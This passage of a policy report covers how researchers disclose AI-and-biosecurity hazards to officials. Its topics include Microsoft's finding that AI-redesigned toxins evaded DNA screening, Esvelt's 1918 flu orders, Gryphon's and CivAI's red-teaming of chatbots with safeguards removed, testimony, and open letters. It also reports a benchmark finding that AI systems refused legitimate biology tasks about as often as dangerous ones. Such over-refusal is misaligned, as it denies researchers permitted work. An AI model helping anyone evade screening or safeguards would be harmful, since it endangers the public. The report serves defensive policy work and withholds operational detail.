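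Horvitz and Wittmann reported the problem to companies that could fix it. Microsoft's *The Paraphrase Project* names two DNA sellers, Twist Bioscience and Integrated DNA Technologies, and describes direct contact with their chief executives and chief scientists. *Preventing the next bioweapon* (2025), an article in MIT's student newspaper, The Tech, gives the number of companies as four.

They also showed a draft to a few trusted people, including some in government. Greg McKelvey, whom The Tech describes as the National Security Council's biosecurity lead at the time, brought the paper to the workshop and told them they probably didn't want to distribute it. Horvitz recalls in the podcast that a biosecurity lead at OSTP called the finding the first "zero day" in AI and biosecurity, a cybersecurity term for a flaw that defenders have had no time to fix because they do not yet know about it.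 The two accounts may describe the same official.

The team followed cybersecurity practice and kept the flaw confidential until there was a fix. Jacob Beal, whose employer RTX BBN Technologies makes one of the screening programs, asked whom the team could safely tell. They reasoned that they could include anyone with the tools and expertise to repeat the experiment within a few hours, because telling such people added little risk and the team needed their help.

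Wittmann says all the major screening platforms had a fix within a week or two, but the team still had to find out whether changes that caught altered ricin would also catch other altered proteins. They extended the test to 72 proteins, 62 of them toxins and 10 from viruses. In about July 2024, they told the members of the International Gene Synthesis Consortium, an industry group, about the flaw and how to get the updated software. The consortium now has more than 40 members in ten countries. The Tech reports that the updated programs identified almost all the potentially hazardous sequences.

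By Wittmann's account, the team wrote the first paper within a month, then spent between 18 months and nearly two years deciding what it could responsibly publish. Government agencies, biosecurity organisations and policy experts gave the team contradictory advice. Some wanted full disclosure so that others could reproduce the work and build better defences, and some thought the possible consequences were too serious.

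The team posted a cautious preprint in December 2024. When they submitted the study to *Science*, the reviewers asked for some of the sensitive details the team had withheld. *The Tech* reports that the journal rejected the first submission because the description was too vague for anyone to reproduce the study. *Science* published *Strengthening nucleic acid biosecurity screening against generative protein design tools* (2025) on 2 October, with much of the missing information included.

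Some officials therefore learned of the flaw roughly a year before the preprint made it public, and the consortium's members about five months before. The delay in publication did not stop anyone from repairing the software, but it prevented outside scientists from examining the evidence and kept the case out of public debate about DNA screening.

### How the tiered access works

The published paper describes the method and results in general terms, and IBBIS holds the rest. Alexanian describes three tiers of withheld material. One contains the altered protein sequences, another adds a record of which sequences the screening software caught, and a third contains the code. The team judged that each could save an attacker some work.

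According to Microsoft's *When AI Meets Biology*, researchers who want access tell IBBIS who they are, where they work and how they intend to use the material. A committee of biosecurity experts reviews each request, and successful applicants sign an agreement with non-disclosure terms. IBBIS can release material more widely when the risk falls, and another organisation can take over if IBBIS closes. Microsoft gave IBBIS an endowment to pay for the system permanently.

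The system is meant to admit most applicants. Alexanian says the designers borrowed from the checks DNA sellers make on their customers, and concentrated on reasons to exclude someone. Anyone from a recognised institution with a plausible purpose should be able to qualify. IBBIS tells rejected applicants why, and they can challenge the decision.

Microsoft believes this is the first time a leading journal has formally endorsed tiered access for an information hazard. An earlier attempt failed. In December 2011, a US advisory board recommended that *Science* and *Nature* publish two studies of altered H5N1 bird flu without the details needed to repeat them. Scientists and health officials with a legitimate need would receive the full versions. But no system existed for deciding who qualified, and participants at a World Health Organization meeting in February 2012 saw no practical way to create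 one quickly. The board reversed its recommendation in March after reviewing revised manuscripts, and both journals published the studies in full.

Microsoft's team had about two years and their company's funding to build what was missing in 2012, but most researchers have neither. IBBIS says it is already discussing similar arrangements with other groups, which could spare them the work of designing their own.

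Tiered access can slow an attacker down, but it can't keep the method secret from everyone. The team assembled its method from open-source tools, so a skilled person could build something similar without applying to IBBIS. This is one reason some researchers want controls on the tools as well. In *A Framework for Managed Access to Biological AI Tools*, a Nuclear Threat Initiative proposal, Carter and Butchello (2026) recommend tiered access to the tools themselves. They argue that this would make misuse less likely and provide a basis for overseeing how people use the tools. Such controls would do little about copies that people have already downloaded.

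### The 1918 influenza orders

In July 2024, MIT biologist Kevin Esvelt told a Senate committee how he had tested whether DNA sellers would refuse an order they ought to question. With the FBI's approval, his team had placed orders with 38 companies for DNA encoding fragments of the 1918 influenza virus, which killed more than 50 million people. Thirty-six of the companies shipped the DNA (Esvelt, 2024).

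A report in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, republished by the University of Nebraska Medical Center, adds that the researchers obtained all the genetic material necessary to recreate the virus, as well as the toxin ricin. To produce the virus, someone would still have to assemble the fragments and carry out difficult laboratory work. The test measured whether sellers would supply the material, and AI had no part in the result.

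Without authorisation, the orders could have looked like preparation for a crime. The FBI's approval gave the researchers some protection. It also gave senators a reason to believe the researchers had acted responsibly, although it did not mean the FBI endorsed their conclusions.

The public descriptions of the test leave out how to repeat it. The Bulletin quotes the conclusion that nearly all the screening practices in use in October 2023 failed to reject "lightly disguised" orders. That phrase shows how weak the checks were without explaining how to get past them. Esvelt gave the senators the name of the virus, the number of sellers and the number that shipped, which is enough for a legislator to see the problem.

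Esvelt pointed out that federal researchers had already published the genetic sequence in 2005. His test revealed that companies would ship the corresponding DNA, and he had to weigh the benefit of telling legislators this against the chance that someone would try to copy him.

Microsoft waited for a repair to the flaw that Horvitz and Wittmann had found, which a few software developers could fix. Esvelt could not do the same, because the weakness he had found was in the practices of 36 companies and no single update would correct it. In *It shouldn’t be easy to buy synthetic DNA fragments*, an article for the public, he wrote that obtaining the fragments was surprisingly easy even from companies that check their customers' orders. If the remedy is a legal requirement, legislators have to hear about the problem before anyone can fix it, and in the United States they often hear about it in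 public.

His testimony also shows how hard it is to persuade legislators of a danger without advertising it to people who might exploit it. He opened by telling the committee that thousands of skilled people can now create infectious viruses from synthetic DNA that anyone can buy. That claim gets a legislator's attention, but it resembles the public statements that Zawahiri said had interested al-Qaeda. Esvelt evidently judged that the need for action outweighed the risk. His judgement is defensible, since specialists had discussed the danger openly for years, but he could have said the same thing in a private briefing at less risk.

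### Benchmarks that withhold their questions

People who write benchmarks face a smaller version of the same choice, because a realistic test of dangerous knowledge may contain some of that knowledge. *ABC-Bench* (Liu, Nedungadi and colleagues, 2026) lists as a principle that a biosecurity benchmark should measure dual-use abilities "while minimizing information hazards". Major AI companies have used the benchmark and refer to its tasks in system cards, so benchmark authors' choices affect what officials read.

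Many authors publish their method and a few test questions but keep the rest private. *BioSecBench-Refusal* (Wintermute, Bhasin and colleagues, 2026) tests whether AI systems refuse dangerous requests. Of its 107 tasks, 61 come from legitimate published research and 46 are invented scenarios with a hidden hazard. The authors released one example of each kind and restrict access to the full set, which they describe as accepted practice in biosecurity research.

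The researchers also published much that outsiders can examine, including the models they tested, the number of runs, the scoring rules and how they distinguished a model's own refusal from a block by the company's filter. A statistician could find a mistake in that material. But their most striking result, that many systems refused legitimate tasks at least as often as dangerous ones, depends on whether the tasks were categorized correctly, and two examples are too few to establish that.

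Another reason to keep benchmark questions private is that developers may train models on public ones, deliberately or by accident, which makes later scores less meaningful. Secrecy is not evidence that the questions are good, so an official reading a score on a private benchmark should ask who outside the team has inspected them.

### A procedure for deciding

Most institutions have no set method for making these decisions. In a working paper that has not been peer reviewed, Atanda and colleagues propose one for RAND's own biosecurity researchers. They tried out its questions in a tabletop exercise and on existing RAND projects.

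The process begins at the proposal stage, when the lead researcher completes a short form about what hazardous information the project might generate, who could misuse it, and what benefits would be lost without it. The form should take less than half an hour, and projects with no apparent hazard proceed without further review. If the form reveals a serious hazard, managers can pause work on the proposal until safeguards are in place.

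Researchers on approved projects complete a longer form within eight weeks of starting, and no later than the project's midpoint. They repeat both forms at the end, before publication, because a project can produce unexpected hazards. Managers review the answers and can bring in a panel of experts for difficult cases.

The researchers score the likelihood of misuse from 1 to 5, on a scale adapted from one that US intelligence agencies use, and score the consequences from 1 to 5 as well. A grid combines the two scores and points to one of four courses of action:

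- proceed without restrictions
- proceed, but publish without hazardous material such as methods or sensitive data
- proceed, but share the results only with selected people who need them
- do not conduct the research.

For example, a project that scores 3 for likelihood and 2 for consequences falls into the intermediate group. RAND would allow the research and publish the findings without the methods or sensitive data.

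The grid is least reliable for the events that worry biosecurity specialists most. Atanda and colleagues acknowledge that it puts probabilities of 0.01% and 1% in the same category. If an attack would kill a million people, those probabilities imply 100 and 10,000 expected deaths, a hundredfold difference that the score doesn't reflect. They advise using extra judgement for unlikely but catastrophic outcomes and, where possible, calculating the expected harm directly. But nobody has a good estimate of such small probabilities, so the calculation may only make a guess look precise.

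The organisation also makes all the decisions itself, and it has an interest in publishing. Even so, the procedure would probably improve on the usual practice of waiting until a paper is ready to submit before thinking about hazards. It makes researchers consider hazards while they can still change the experiment, and it makes them record the reasons for their decisions.

### What the law restricts

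Under the executive order that has governed American classification since 2009, officials can classify information, however dangerous, only if the government owns it, controls it or had it produced. The Atomic Energy Act makes an exception for nuclear weapons by treating certain information about their design as secret from the moment someone creates it, but biology has no equivalent law. A university or company that funds its own research can usually decide what to publish about a weakness it discovers, unless a contract, funding condition or export rule restricts publication.

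Classification matters more once the government becomes involved. An agency that repeats an experiment may classify the results, and can then share them only with people who hold a security clearance, have signed a non-disclosure agreement and need the information for their work. Researchers can't apply for a clearance on their own, because a government agency has to sponsor them, often through a contractor. The original researchers may therefore never learn whether the government confirmed their discovery. Some of the officials they want to reach also lack a clearance.

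Researchers also lose control of what they hand over. One expert whom Atanda and colleagues consulted warned that it is very difficult to limit the spread of information after giving it to the government, even on a need-to-know basis. Freedom-of-information requests can cover unclassified documents held by a federal agency, though exemptions may protect them. Researchers might therefore show officials the sensitive pages in a meeting and leave behind only a summary.

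Export controls can apply to unclassified research. The Commerce Department's rules cover goods and some technical information, including technology for developing or producing certain pathogens and toxins. Giving controlled information to a foreign citizen inside the United States can count as an export to that person's country. A laboratory with international staff could therefore need a licence to discuss a result internally.

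The rules generally exempt published information and fundamental research that scientists intend to publish. Tiered access may therefore bring scientists under controls that they would usually avoid by publishing everything, for example if they withhold the most dangerous part of their work and send it privately to a colleague abroad. Much of what researchers withhold is not controlled technology, but they need legal advice to be sure, and they should get it before promising access to anyone.

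Other countries have different rules. In 2012, the Dutch government required the virologist Ron Fouchier to obtain an export licence before sending his paper, one of the two bird flu studies, to *Science* for publication. He objected that the research was basic science, but applied for the licence and received it. A team with members in several countries may have to follow the strictest of those countries' rules.

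### Whether anyone can check a withheld finding

Secrecy makes a claim harder to test, which people who profit from alarm can exploit. A company can describe a frightening result that supports its preferred policy, then cite safety as a reason to withhold the evidence. Even honest researchers make mistakes that outsiders would catch. An official who sees only a summary can't easily distinguish a strong finding from a weak one.

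The software from Microsoft's study was withheld so that nobody could develop countermeasures to it. A scientist commenting for Science Media Centre Spain saw this as further evidence that this type of defence is weak. The point is fair, since a determined attacker may eventually work out how the software operates. But a defence that delays attackers is still useful, and Beal's colleagues never claimed to have solved the problem permanently.

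One reply to the general objection is that vetted people can examine material withheld from the public. The reviewers at *Science* pressed the Microsoft team for withheld details, and IBBIS now allows qualified scientists to inspect the data and code. This is much better than asking readers to trust a summary. But the access system is not fully independent, because Microsoft pays for it and Alexanian, who helped design it at IBBIS, is a co-author of the study. The system would be more credible if a critic of the study obtained the material and published an assessment.

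Government scientists can also run their own tests. In June 2025, NIST posted an abstract of *Experimental Evaluation of AI-Driven Protein Design Risks Using Safe Biological Proxies* (Ikonomova, Wittmann and colleagues, 2025). The team used harmless proteins as substitutes for toxins to test whether redesigned proteins still work, a question the Microsoft study had left open. Many designs had the right predicted structure but did not necessarily keep their activity. The team concluded that current tools could not yet reliably rewrite a protein so that it both worked and evaded screening.

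Given that result, a researcher can accurately tell an official that the software missed thousands of redesigned toxins in a computer test, but it would be misleading to imply that all of them would have been poisonous. The researchers learned this without making any dangerous proteins. Three of them, Horvitz, Wittmann and James Diggans of Twist Bioscience, had also worked on the original study, so this was not an independent replication, but they had little reason to play down their own discovery.

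When researchers publish their methods but withhold the dangerous items, as Wintermute and colleagues did, another team can run a third kind of check by writing its own tasks with the same method and seeing whether it gets similar results. Readers have less need to see the withheld items if the results are similar, and good reason to ask for an inspection if they are not.

All of these checks take time and specialist skill. Ikonomova and colleagues found that testing redesigned proteins took significant time, technical skill and resources, even with safe substitutes. A government that expects researchers to keep dangerous details private will have to pay for laboratories and staff able to verify those details.

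## Briefings, hearings and open letters

Researchers brief officials privately, speak to groups of congressional staff, testify at hearings and sign open letters. In a private briefing, they can show material they would never publish and officials can question them about it, but nobody outside the room can check their claims. A witness at a public hearing has to leave out anything sensitive, but the written testimony and its sources stay on the record. An open letter has room for very little evidence and mainly shows legislators who supports a request and how many supporters it has.

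### The test tubes at the White House

In 2023, Rocco Casagrande of Gryphon Scientific went to the White House to brief officials on the many ways AI could teach people to make dangerous viruses. According to Bloomberg Law's *AI-Made Bioweapons Are Washington's Latest Security Obsession* (2024), he carried a black box, slightly bigger than a Rubik's Cube, holding a dozen test tubes of ingredients that could cause the next pandemic if someone assembled them correctly. A chatbot had helped him identify the ingredients. He later gave his red-teaming results to a Senate forum.

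The demonstration showed that a chatbot's answer could correspond to real materials small enough to hold in one hand. That was worth showing in 2023, when many people knew chatbots mainly for making things up. But few of the officials could have judged whether these were the right materials, so they had to trust Casagrande.

The demonstration did not show that a beginner could have done the same. Casagrande is a biochemist and a former United Nations weapons inspector, so he knew what to ask and which answers to believe. He also had no virus in the box, and "if assembled correctly" covers most of the difficult work, including steps at which most novices failed in the later laboratory trial. Nor did the demonstration show whether he would have found the same ingredients with a search engine. In his written statement to the Senate forum that December, Casagrande called the lack of any sufficiently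 large comparison "a major shortcoming of our work so far". That caveat comes a page after the alarming results, and people who saw the test tubes may remember them long after forgetting any caveat that came with them.

Anthropic had hired Gryphon to spend more than 150 hours testing its chatbot Claude and declined to comment further on the findings, according to Semafor's *AI assisted bioterrorism is top concern for OpenAI and Anthropic*. A private briefing could therefore give officials information that the public did not have. Because officials were hearing about the danger from a contractor to one of the companies involved, they had reason to seek a second opinion, though not to dismiss Gryphon's.

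The briefing's effect is harder to establish. Bloomberg Law reported that Casagrande reached White House officials and that, by August 2024, the subject had become a preoccupation in Washington. In October 2023, President Biden signed an executive order on AI that, among other things, directed the government to reduce the misuse of synthetic DNA and RNA. The briefing may have influenced the order, but the timing alone can't establish that. The head of Anthropic had given the Senate a similar warning that July, and specialists had wanted better DNA screening for many years.

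Others have since tried live demonstrations. Lucas Hansen, co-founder of the nonprofit CivAI, built an app in which popular AI models, stripped of their safeguards, gave what appeared to be step-by-step instructions for making dangerous pathogens, according to an unsigned copy of a news article, *The AI Safety Demo That Caused Alarm in Washington*. A viewer without laboratory training can see that the safeguards have failed, but can't tell whether the instructions would work. Unless specialists have checked the instructions, a researcher giving such a demonstration should claim only that the safeguards failed.

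### Briefings for congressional staff

Most contact with Congress is less dramatic. An organisation with staff in Washington books a room, invites people from members' offices and committees, and chooses a panel. On 17 September, almost certainly in 2024, the Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI) and the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation hosted a briefing on preventing biological catastrophe. John Tierney, a former congressman who ran the arms control centre, opened it. The panel consisted of the National Security Council's director for biodefence, a George Mason University professor and a specialist from the consultancy Deloitte. They discussed oversight of risky research and two steps Congress could take: creating a lead agency for biosecurity and requiring DNA screening by law, with incentives to help sellers comply.

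The panel let congressional staff question a White House official and outside experts together. An official can explain what the administration is already doing, which saves staff from drafting a bill to do the same thing. However, a serving official on a panel usually can't criticise the administration's policy, so the outside experts have to do that.

For further reading, NTI directed people to its report *The Convergence of Artificial Intelligence and the Life Sciences*, published on 30 October 2023. Two of the report's authors, Sarah Carter and Jaime Yassif, had presented it at a lunchtime event on Capitol Hill nine days after publication. Staff can consult a report when they write a bill months later, but reports go out of date, and this one was nearly a year old by the September briefing.

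Drew Endy is a Stanford bioengineer and a fellow at the Hoover Institution, a think tank at the university. Hoover says he held a dozen meetings over two days with members of Congress, their staff and senior administration officials to present *Biosecurity Really*, a report with nine groups of recommendations. On the same trip, his team ran a half-day "boot camp" with nearly a dozen speakers for 20 mid-level and senior congressional staffers from both parties. It was the team's second boot camp, and they planned a two-day course at Stanford for February 2026.

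A private meeting is best for making a specific request to one office. The boot camp was meant to teach staff enough biology and security to evaluate requests from anyone. Mike Kuiken, a Hoover fellow, said Congress needed "practical biosecurity fluency, not just policy papers". He is probably right, but the people who provide the training also choose what it covers. Endy's team, for example, taught staff about using biology to secure biology, an approach their own report recommends.

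On 12 June 2025, the Federation of American Scientists brought more than 50 people from universities, companies and government to a Washington hotel for a roundtable on AI and biology. Staff from the offices of Senator Chuck Schumer and Representative Chrissy Houlahan attended, along with officials from the National Security Commission on Emerging Biotechnology. Participants received three background papers beforehand, so they did not have to spend the meeting on definitions. *Artificial Intelligence and Biological Risks* (2026), the federation's summary of the roundtable, came out seven months later.

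At this event, congressional staff could hear experts disagree. Some participants stressed that chatbots were giving more people access to biological knowledge. Others replied that practical skill, unpredictable experiments and poor data still limited what anyone could do with that knowledge. An official who hears a single briefer rarely learns where specialists differ. However, the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on the dangers of advanced AI, paid for the event, and one of its employees wrote the background paper on how to frame the risks. The Federation of American Scientists also states that participants did not necessarily endorse the policy options in its report, so it would be misleading to present those options as the view of 50 experts.

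The hosts wrote all these accounts, which describe who spoke and on what topics, but not what the staff did afterwards. The accounts can show that offices received the information, and perhaps that some staff understood it.

### A trial of matching researchers with offices

The best evidence that contact with researchers can change what legislators do comes from child and family policy rather than AI. In *Lawmakers' use of scientific evidence can be improved* (2021), Crowley, Scott and colleagues tested a programme for connecting researchers with congressional offices working in that area.

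The programme's staff first asked congressional offices what they were working on. They also trained researchers to deal with Congress, then introduced them to offices with matching interests. To test whether this worked, the team randomly assigned nearly a hundred offices to either the programme or a comparison group. They randomised the researchers too, so they could measure the effects on both offices and researchers.

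Afterwards, offices in the programme valued research more as a way to understand issues than the comparison offices did. They also used more research evidence in the bills they introduced. Researchers in the programme reported knowing more about policy and being more involved in it.

Because offices were selected at random to take part, this is much stronger evidence of cause than any host's account of its own briefing. But the first result relies on self-reports from staff who knew whether they had received help. The second measures what offices wrote into bills, most of which never become law. A member may also cite a study to support a position they already held. Each group had fewer than fifty offices, so the trial could only roughly estimate the size of any effect. Some of the people who ran the programme also evaluated it, so an independent replication would be valuable.

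The programme's effect could be weaker for findings on AI and biology than for child and family research, because the evidence goes out of date faster, researchers withhold part of it, and large companies have an interest in the outcome. The part most likely to transfer is the programme's first step, in which staff found out what an office was already working on before sending anyone to talk to it. Researchers with an alarming result tend to start with that result instead.

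### Pannu's testimony to the House

On 17 December 2025, Jassi Pannu, a physician at the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security, testified to the House Energy and Commerce Committee's subcommittee on oversight and investigations. House witnesses usually get about five minutes to speak, so most of their argument has to go in the written testimony. In *Examining Biosecurity at the Intersection of AI and Biology*, Pannu (2025) put her requests on the first full page, before any evidence, so a staffer who read no further would still know what she wanted.

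She began by saying that she had treated patients during the worst of the COVID-19 pandemic, worked in Uganda and built diagnostic tools at Google. This background showed members that she had seen epidemics and was not hostile to technology. After making her requests, she described what AI can do in biology and how it could help detect outbreaks and develop medicines. She turned to the dangers only after that, and finished by returning to each request and giving the reasons for it. Members who mainly wanted American biotechnology to succeed could therefore read half the testimony without finding anything to oppose.

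Pannu made five main requests and named the body that should act in each:

- Congress should authorise CAISI to define which few biological AI models pose a danger to society, and to revise the definition at least every six months.
- Congress should fund CAISI to track the benefits and risks of chatbots, AI agents and laboratory robots.
- OSTP should set rules for access to the most dangerous biological data.
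- NIH should make sure that its current revision of biosafety rules covers organisms and toxins designed with AI.
- Congress should pass a law on gene synthesis and put a single agency in charge of it.

The NIH request is a good example of turning a technical finding into something an official can use, because members could see the gap in NIH's guidelines without understanding the model. Scientists had recently used AI to write complete genomes for viruses that infect bacteria, and the viruses worked in the laboratory. NIH's guidelines are designed for research in which a scientist deliberately chooses each genetic change, and reviewers judge the danger from those choices. When a model generates the design, nobody has made those choices. Pannu asked NIH to specify when a human expert has to review such a design and how that expert should decide on precautions.

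Pannu also told the subcommittee's members that they could call for the release of a new framework for DNA screening. A presidential order of May 2025 had given OSTP 90 days to replace the existing framework, and by December the replacement was months late. The request suited an oversight subcommittee, which can't pass a law by itself but can demand an explanation.

Her evidence on chatbots came mostly from benchmarks. She cited the Virology Capabilities Test, on which some models outperformed expert virologists, but she also reported that the best models had not yet beaten experts on a broad academic exam and needed significant development before they could do computational biology without supervision. She attributed claims about biological design tools to the developers and outside researchers who had made them, and acknowledged that the current tools had "significant performance limitations".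 She included 32 references, so a staffer could check nearly all of this.

The weakest passage concerns uplift. Pannu wrote that it "increases the number of users capable of carrying out a bioweapons attack". She was explaining the term, but a hurried reader could think someone had measured such an increase, and nobody had. The results of the large laboratory trial were not yet public. RAND's experiment was public and had found no significant effect, but she did not cite it. Citing it would have done little harm to her case, because none of her requests depended on chatbots already being dangerous.

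Tom Inglesby, of the same Johns Hopkins centre, had testified to a Senate subcommittee in November 2023 and also put his requests first, in nearly the same words. He mentioned more than 20 sessions held for congressional offices over three years. The members' staff had probably heard many of the arguments before the hearing, though a hearing may be the only part of this work the public sees.

### Amodei's warning to the Senate

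Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, told a Senate Judiciary subcommittee on 25 July 2023 that the use of AI to develop and deliver biological weapons was a medium-term risk that might be only a few years away. He said his company had spent six months on "an intensive study" with biosecurity experts (Kasperowicz, 2023, *AI could deliver bioweapons capabilities to bad actors, safety chief warns*, Fox News). According to The Washington Times (2023), he said the study had found early signs of danger.

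Amodei knew things that Pannu didn't, because his company could test its own unreleased models and remove their safeguards. He also got far more attention, since newspapers report it the same day when the head of an AI company warns senators about his own industry's products. But while Pannu's readers could look up her sources, the senators had to rely on Amodei's description of a study that his company had commissioned and mostly kept private.

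His motives were open to interpretation, and a senator could not determine from them whether his warning was true. A company that admits its products could become dangerous invites regulation, which gives the warning some credibility. But the warning also advertises how capable the products are, and strict rules may be easier for a large company to meet than for its smaller competitors.

The six months match the dates of Gryphon's work for Anthropic, so Amodei's testimony, Casagrande's briefing at the White House and his statement to the Senate forum very probably drew on overlapping tests. An official who encountered all three could easily have counted them as independent confirmations. Researchers can prevent this by telling officials where else the same results have appeared.

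The laboratory trial two years later gave his forecast little support, at least for novices using the chatbots of the time. The forecast may have been reasonable when he made it, but hearing transcripts are not updated to reflect later evidence.

### Letters from members of Congress

Research can also reach the executive branch through a legislator. On 18 October 2022, before ChatGPT's release, Representative Anna Eshoo of California wrote to the national security adviser and OSTP about AI and biosecurity. According to DataGuidance's *USA* (2022), a summary for lawyers, she argued that models built to design new medicines could easily be changed to design lethal molecules. She had already written to OSTP about an image generator that its developer had released without adequate safeguards, and she presented the biological danger as a more serious case of the same problem.

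The summary does not name the research behind her claim. The most likely source is *Dual Use of Artificial-Intelligence-Powered Drug Discovery*, which Fabio Urbina and colleagues had published that March. They had shown on a computer that a drug-discovery model could propose large numbers of toxic chemicals. If Eshoo relied on it, she was extending a result about chemicals to biology. The concern was reasonable, but a pathogen has to survive and spread, so designing one is a different and generally harder problem.

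No public reply from either office is known. Eshoo then introduced a bill in July 2023 with Representative Dan Crenshaw, a Texas Republican. It would have required the health department's preparedness office to assess whether AI could help develop new pathogens or weapons. Eshoo said the bill would ensure Congress understood the new threats (statement reproduced in Vote Smart's *Reps Eshoo, Crenshaw Introduce Bill to Address AI Threats on Biosecurity*). The bill tracker Congress Docket (2023) lists its last action as referral to a committee, three days after introduction.

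A letter like Eshoo's is easy for a member to send and does not oblige the recipient to act. It is more useful when the recipient already has a related decision to make. In April 2024, ten members of Congress, five from each party, led a letter to OSTP about DNA screening. Its text (Office of Rep. Julia Brownley, 2024) is much more detailed than the summary of Eshoo's letter. The members wanted a secure database through which DNA sellers could warn one another about suspicious orders, better checks on foreign customers, and confidential tests in which outsiders would try to order dangerous sequences. OSTP published its screening framework on 29 April. The letter came so late in the drafting that it probably did more to show bipartisan support than to change the framework.

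### The open letter of June 2026

On 3 June 2026, a large group of AI executives, scientists and security experts published an open letter to Congress. They asked for a law requiring screening by companies that sell synthetic DNA and RNA, or the machines that make them. They also wanted sellers to keep records, so that investigators could trace a dangerous product even if each order had looked harmless. *AI CEOs from OpenAI, Anthropic, and Microsoft set aside their rivalry* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) names the organisers as the conservative-leaning Foundation for American Innovation and the nonpartisan Institute for Progress.

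The heads of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Microsoft AI signed the letter, as did the Nobel laureate David Baker, who designs proteins. Twist Bioscience and Ansa Biotechnologies, which make synthetic DNA and would have to obey the law, also signed. Their support was especially useful because legislators usually expect an industry to resist new rules. Companies that already pay for screening also have a commercial reason to want the law, since competitors that skip screening can charge less.

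Other signatories were known for doubting the AI companies' claims, including Sayash Kapoor, a computer scientist who has criticised exaggerated predictions about AI. Ben Brooks, who also signed, wrote that the letter brought together "some unusual bedfellows" and that he hoped it would "spur progress on the Hill", according to the Berkman Klein Center's *An Open Letter in Support of Mandatory Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening* (2026).

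The letter's wording helps to explain how they could all sign, because even a sceptic could accept each step of its argument. The full text, in GEN's *In Support of Mandatory Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening and Recordkeeping* (2026), acknowledges that the evidence about present-day threats is "genuinely mixed". The signatories claimed only that models outperform virologists on questions about laboratory procedures and are improving fast, so lack of knowledge may become less of a barrier. They added that support for screening "does not depend on any particular view of AI", because scientists had recommended it for decades. The request was also narrow enough for legislators to act on, and senators from both parties had already introduced a similar bill in February.

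Later accounts dropped much of the caution. In Fortune's headline, the executives warned that AI was making it "too easy to design and create bioweapons". The Decoder's *AI can now coach amateur virologists* turned a result about exam questions into a claim about teaching beginners. Christine Wormuth, the head of NTI, signed the letter and wrote the next day that AI and DNA synthesis together "can meaningfully lower the barrier to misuse", whereas the letter had described this as a real possibility. Most staffers will see a headline or a signatory's summary before they see the letter, so it would help if organisers sent offices a short summary that includes the qualification.

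Alongside the letter, the Institute for Progress published a longer policy brief that gave staff the details and research the letter left out. On the same day, OpenAI announced a programme offering vetted users access to its models for biodefence. mattsbiodefense (2026), in *Five Things*, a newsletter that supports mandatory screening, called the timing "a coordinated PR moment". The criticism is fair, but it concerns OpenAI's motives more than the merits of screening, which many signatories with no product to sell also supported.

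One direct response on record came later in June, when Senator Jon Ossoff, a Georgia Democrat, wrote to OSTP's director, Michael Kratsios, about the missing replacement for the 2024 screening framework. His letter (Office of Sen. Jon Ossoff, 2026) quotes the open letter and cites both Urbina's study and Microsoft's study of redesigned toxins. His press release confirms that he opened the inquiry after the researchers and executives had published their appeal. This is better evidence of influence than exists for Casagrande's briefing or Eshoo's letter, because a named official cited the source as a reason for acting. However, Ossoff's action was an inquiry to the White House, not the law the signatories had requested.

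### Access, turnover, charity law and time

Researchers can rarely arrange much of this alone. A think tank with a Washington office supported Endy, and two policy organisations recruited signatories for the June letter and wrote to Congress. A university scientist with an important result but no such connections will usually do better approaching a group that already holds staff briefings than writing to members individually. But the group will have its own policies to promote, and officials may come to associate the finding with those policies.

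The people who receive a briefing may soon leave. By the end of the Biden administration, about 30 people at the White House worked on biosecurity. The Trump administration cut the team, and at times nobody there worked on the subject full-time, according to The Jerusalem Post's summary of a Washington Post investigation. The White House also removed the entire staff of its pandemic preparedness office, then revived the office when Ebola spread in Africa in spring 2026, The Philadelphia Inquirer reports. A researcher who got to know these officials in 2023 and 2024 would have lost almost all of those contacts. Committee staff and career officials in the departments may stay longer, and a written summary gives their successors a starting point.

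American lobbying law also applies to charities, but it restricts them less than many researchers assume. A charity with tax-exempt status under section 501(c)(3) may lobby as long as this is not a substantial part of its activities. Most charities can choose a clearer test based on spending, which lets them spend 20% of the first $500,000 of their budget on lobbying and a declining share of the rest, up to a total of $1 million a year. A charity with a budget of $2 million could spend $250,000.

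Here, lobbying means trying to influence legislation, generally by taking a position on a particular bill or proposal. Explaining a study's findings does not count, nor does a balanced analysis that gives readers enough facts to reach their own conclusion, or testimony that a committee has requested in writing. Asking Congress to pass a screening mandate probably does count. Private foundations face much stricter rules, and researchers generally can't use federal grant money to lobby. Anyone planning to make a specific request should therefore find out who is paying for their time.

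Delay is also a problem because AI models change while researchers arrange meetings. One participant in the Federation of American Scientists' roundtable pointed out that research shaping policy in 2025 had come out in 2024 and used models from 2022. The federation published its account of the discussion seven months after the event. Researchers can shorten the delay by briefing the relevant offices as soon as a result is sound and sending the full report later.

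## Reports from AI companies

AI developers hold much of the evidence that officials want. They can test a model months before release with its safeguards off, and they can often see what users ask for. Outside researchers usually get the released version with the safeguards on, and no government routinely sees users' conversations. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) argues that providers now have a view of real-world use that "even governments and intergovernmental organizations lack".

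Companies publish some of this evidence and describe some of it to officials in private. A few laws now require some reporting, but in the United States most of it is still voluntary, so companies usually decide what officials learn and when.

### How a threshold leads to an announcement

When a developer decides that a model has reached a capability threshold, it usually announces the decision. *Preparing for future AI capabilities in biology* (2025) explains how OpenAI decides. The company tests its models during training. A group of senior staff reviews the results and the planned safeguards, then advises the company's leaders on whether a release would be safe. A committee of the board oversees the decision. OpenAI rates a model "High" in biology if it could give novices with basic relevant training meaningful help that enables them to create biological or chemical threats. The company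 promises not to release a High model until it is confident that it has sufficiently reduced the risks.

OpenAI announced on 18 June 2025 that it expected its upcoming models to reach the level of biological capability it calls "High". The technology site eWeek headlined its story *OpenAI Warns Its Next AI Models May Help Create Bioweapons*. In July, OpenAI released ChatGPT agent, which can use a web browser and other tools to carry out tasks for a user. It was the first model the company treated as High in biology.

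OpenAI had not shown that ChatGPT agent could help a novice make a weapon, and NTI's *Risky Business* praised the company for applying the rating "even without definitive evidence of risk". OpenAI had already acknowledged in June that its assessments rest on "hard-to-test assumptions" about how someone would make a biological weapon, and that they can't definitively predict misuse. The large laboratory trial that same summer, mostly using slightly earlier models, found no significant benefit for novices. This result doesn't contradict the rating, which was a precaution taken before anyone had measured the effect, but an official who hears about both may conclude that one must be wrong.

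Anthropic had made a similar decision two months earlier. When it released Claude Opus 4 in May 2025, it turned on stronger protections, called AI Safety Level 3. Anthropic described this as a precaution. The model had done well enough on the company's tests that Anthropic could no longer rule out the danger.

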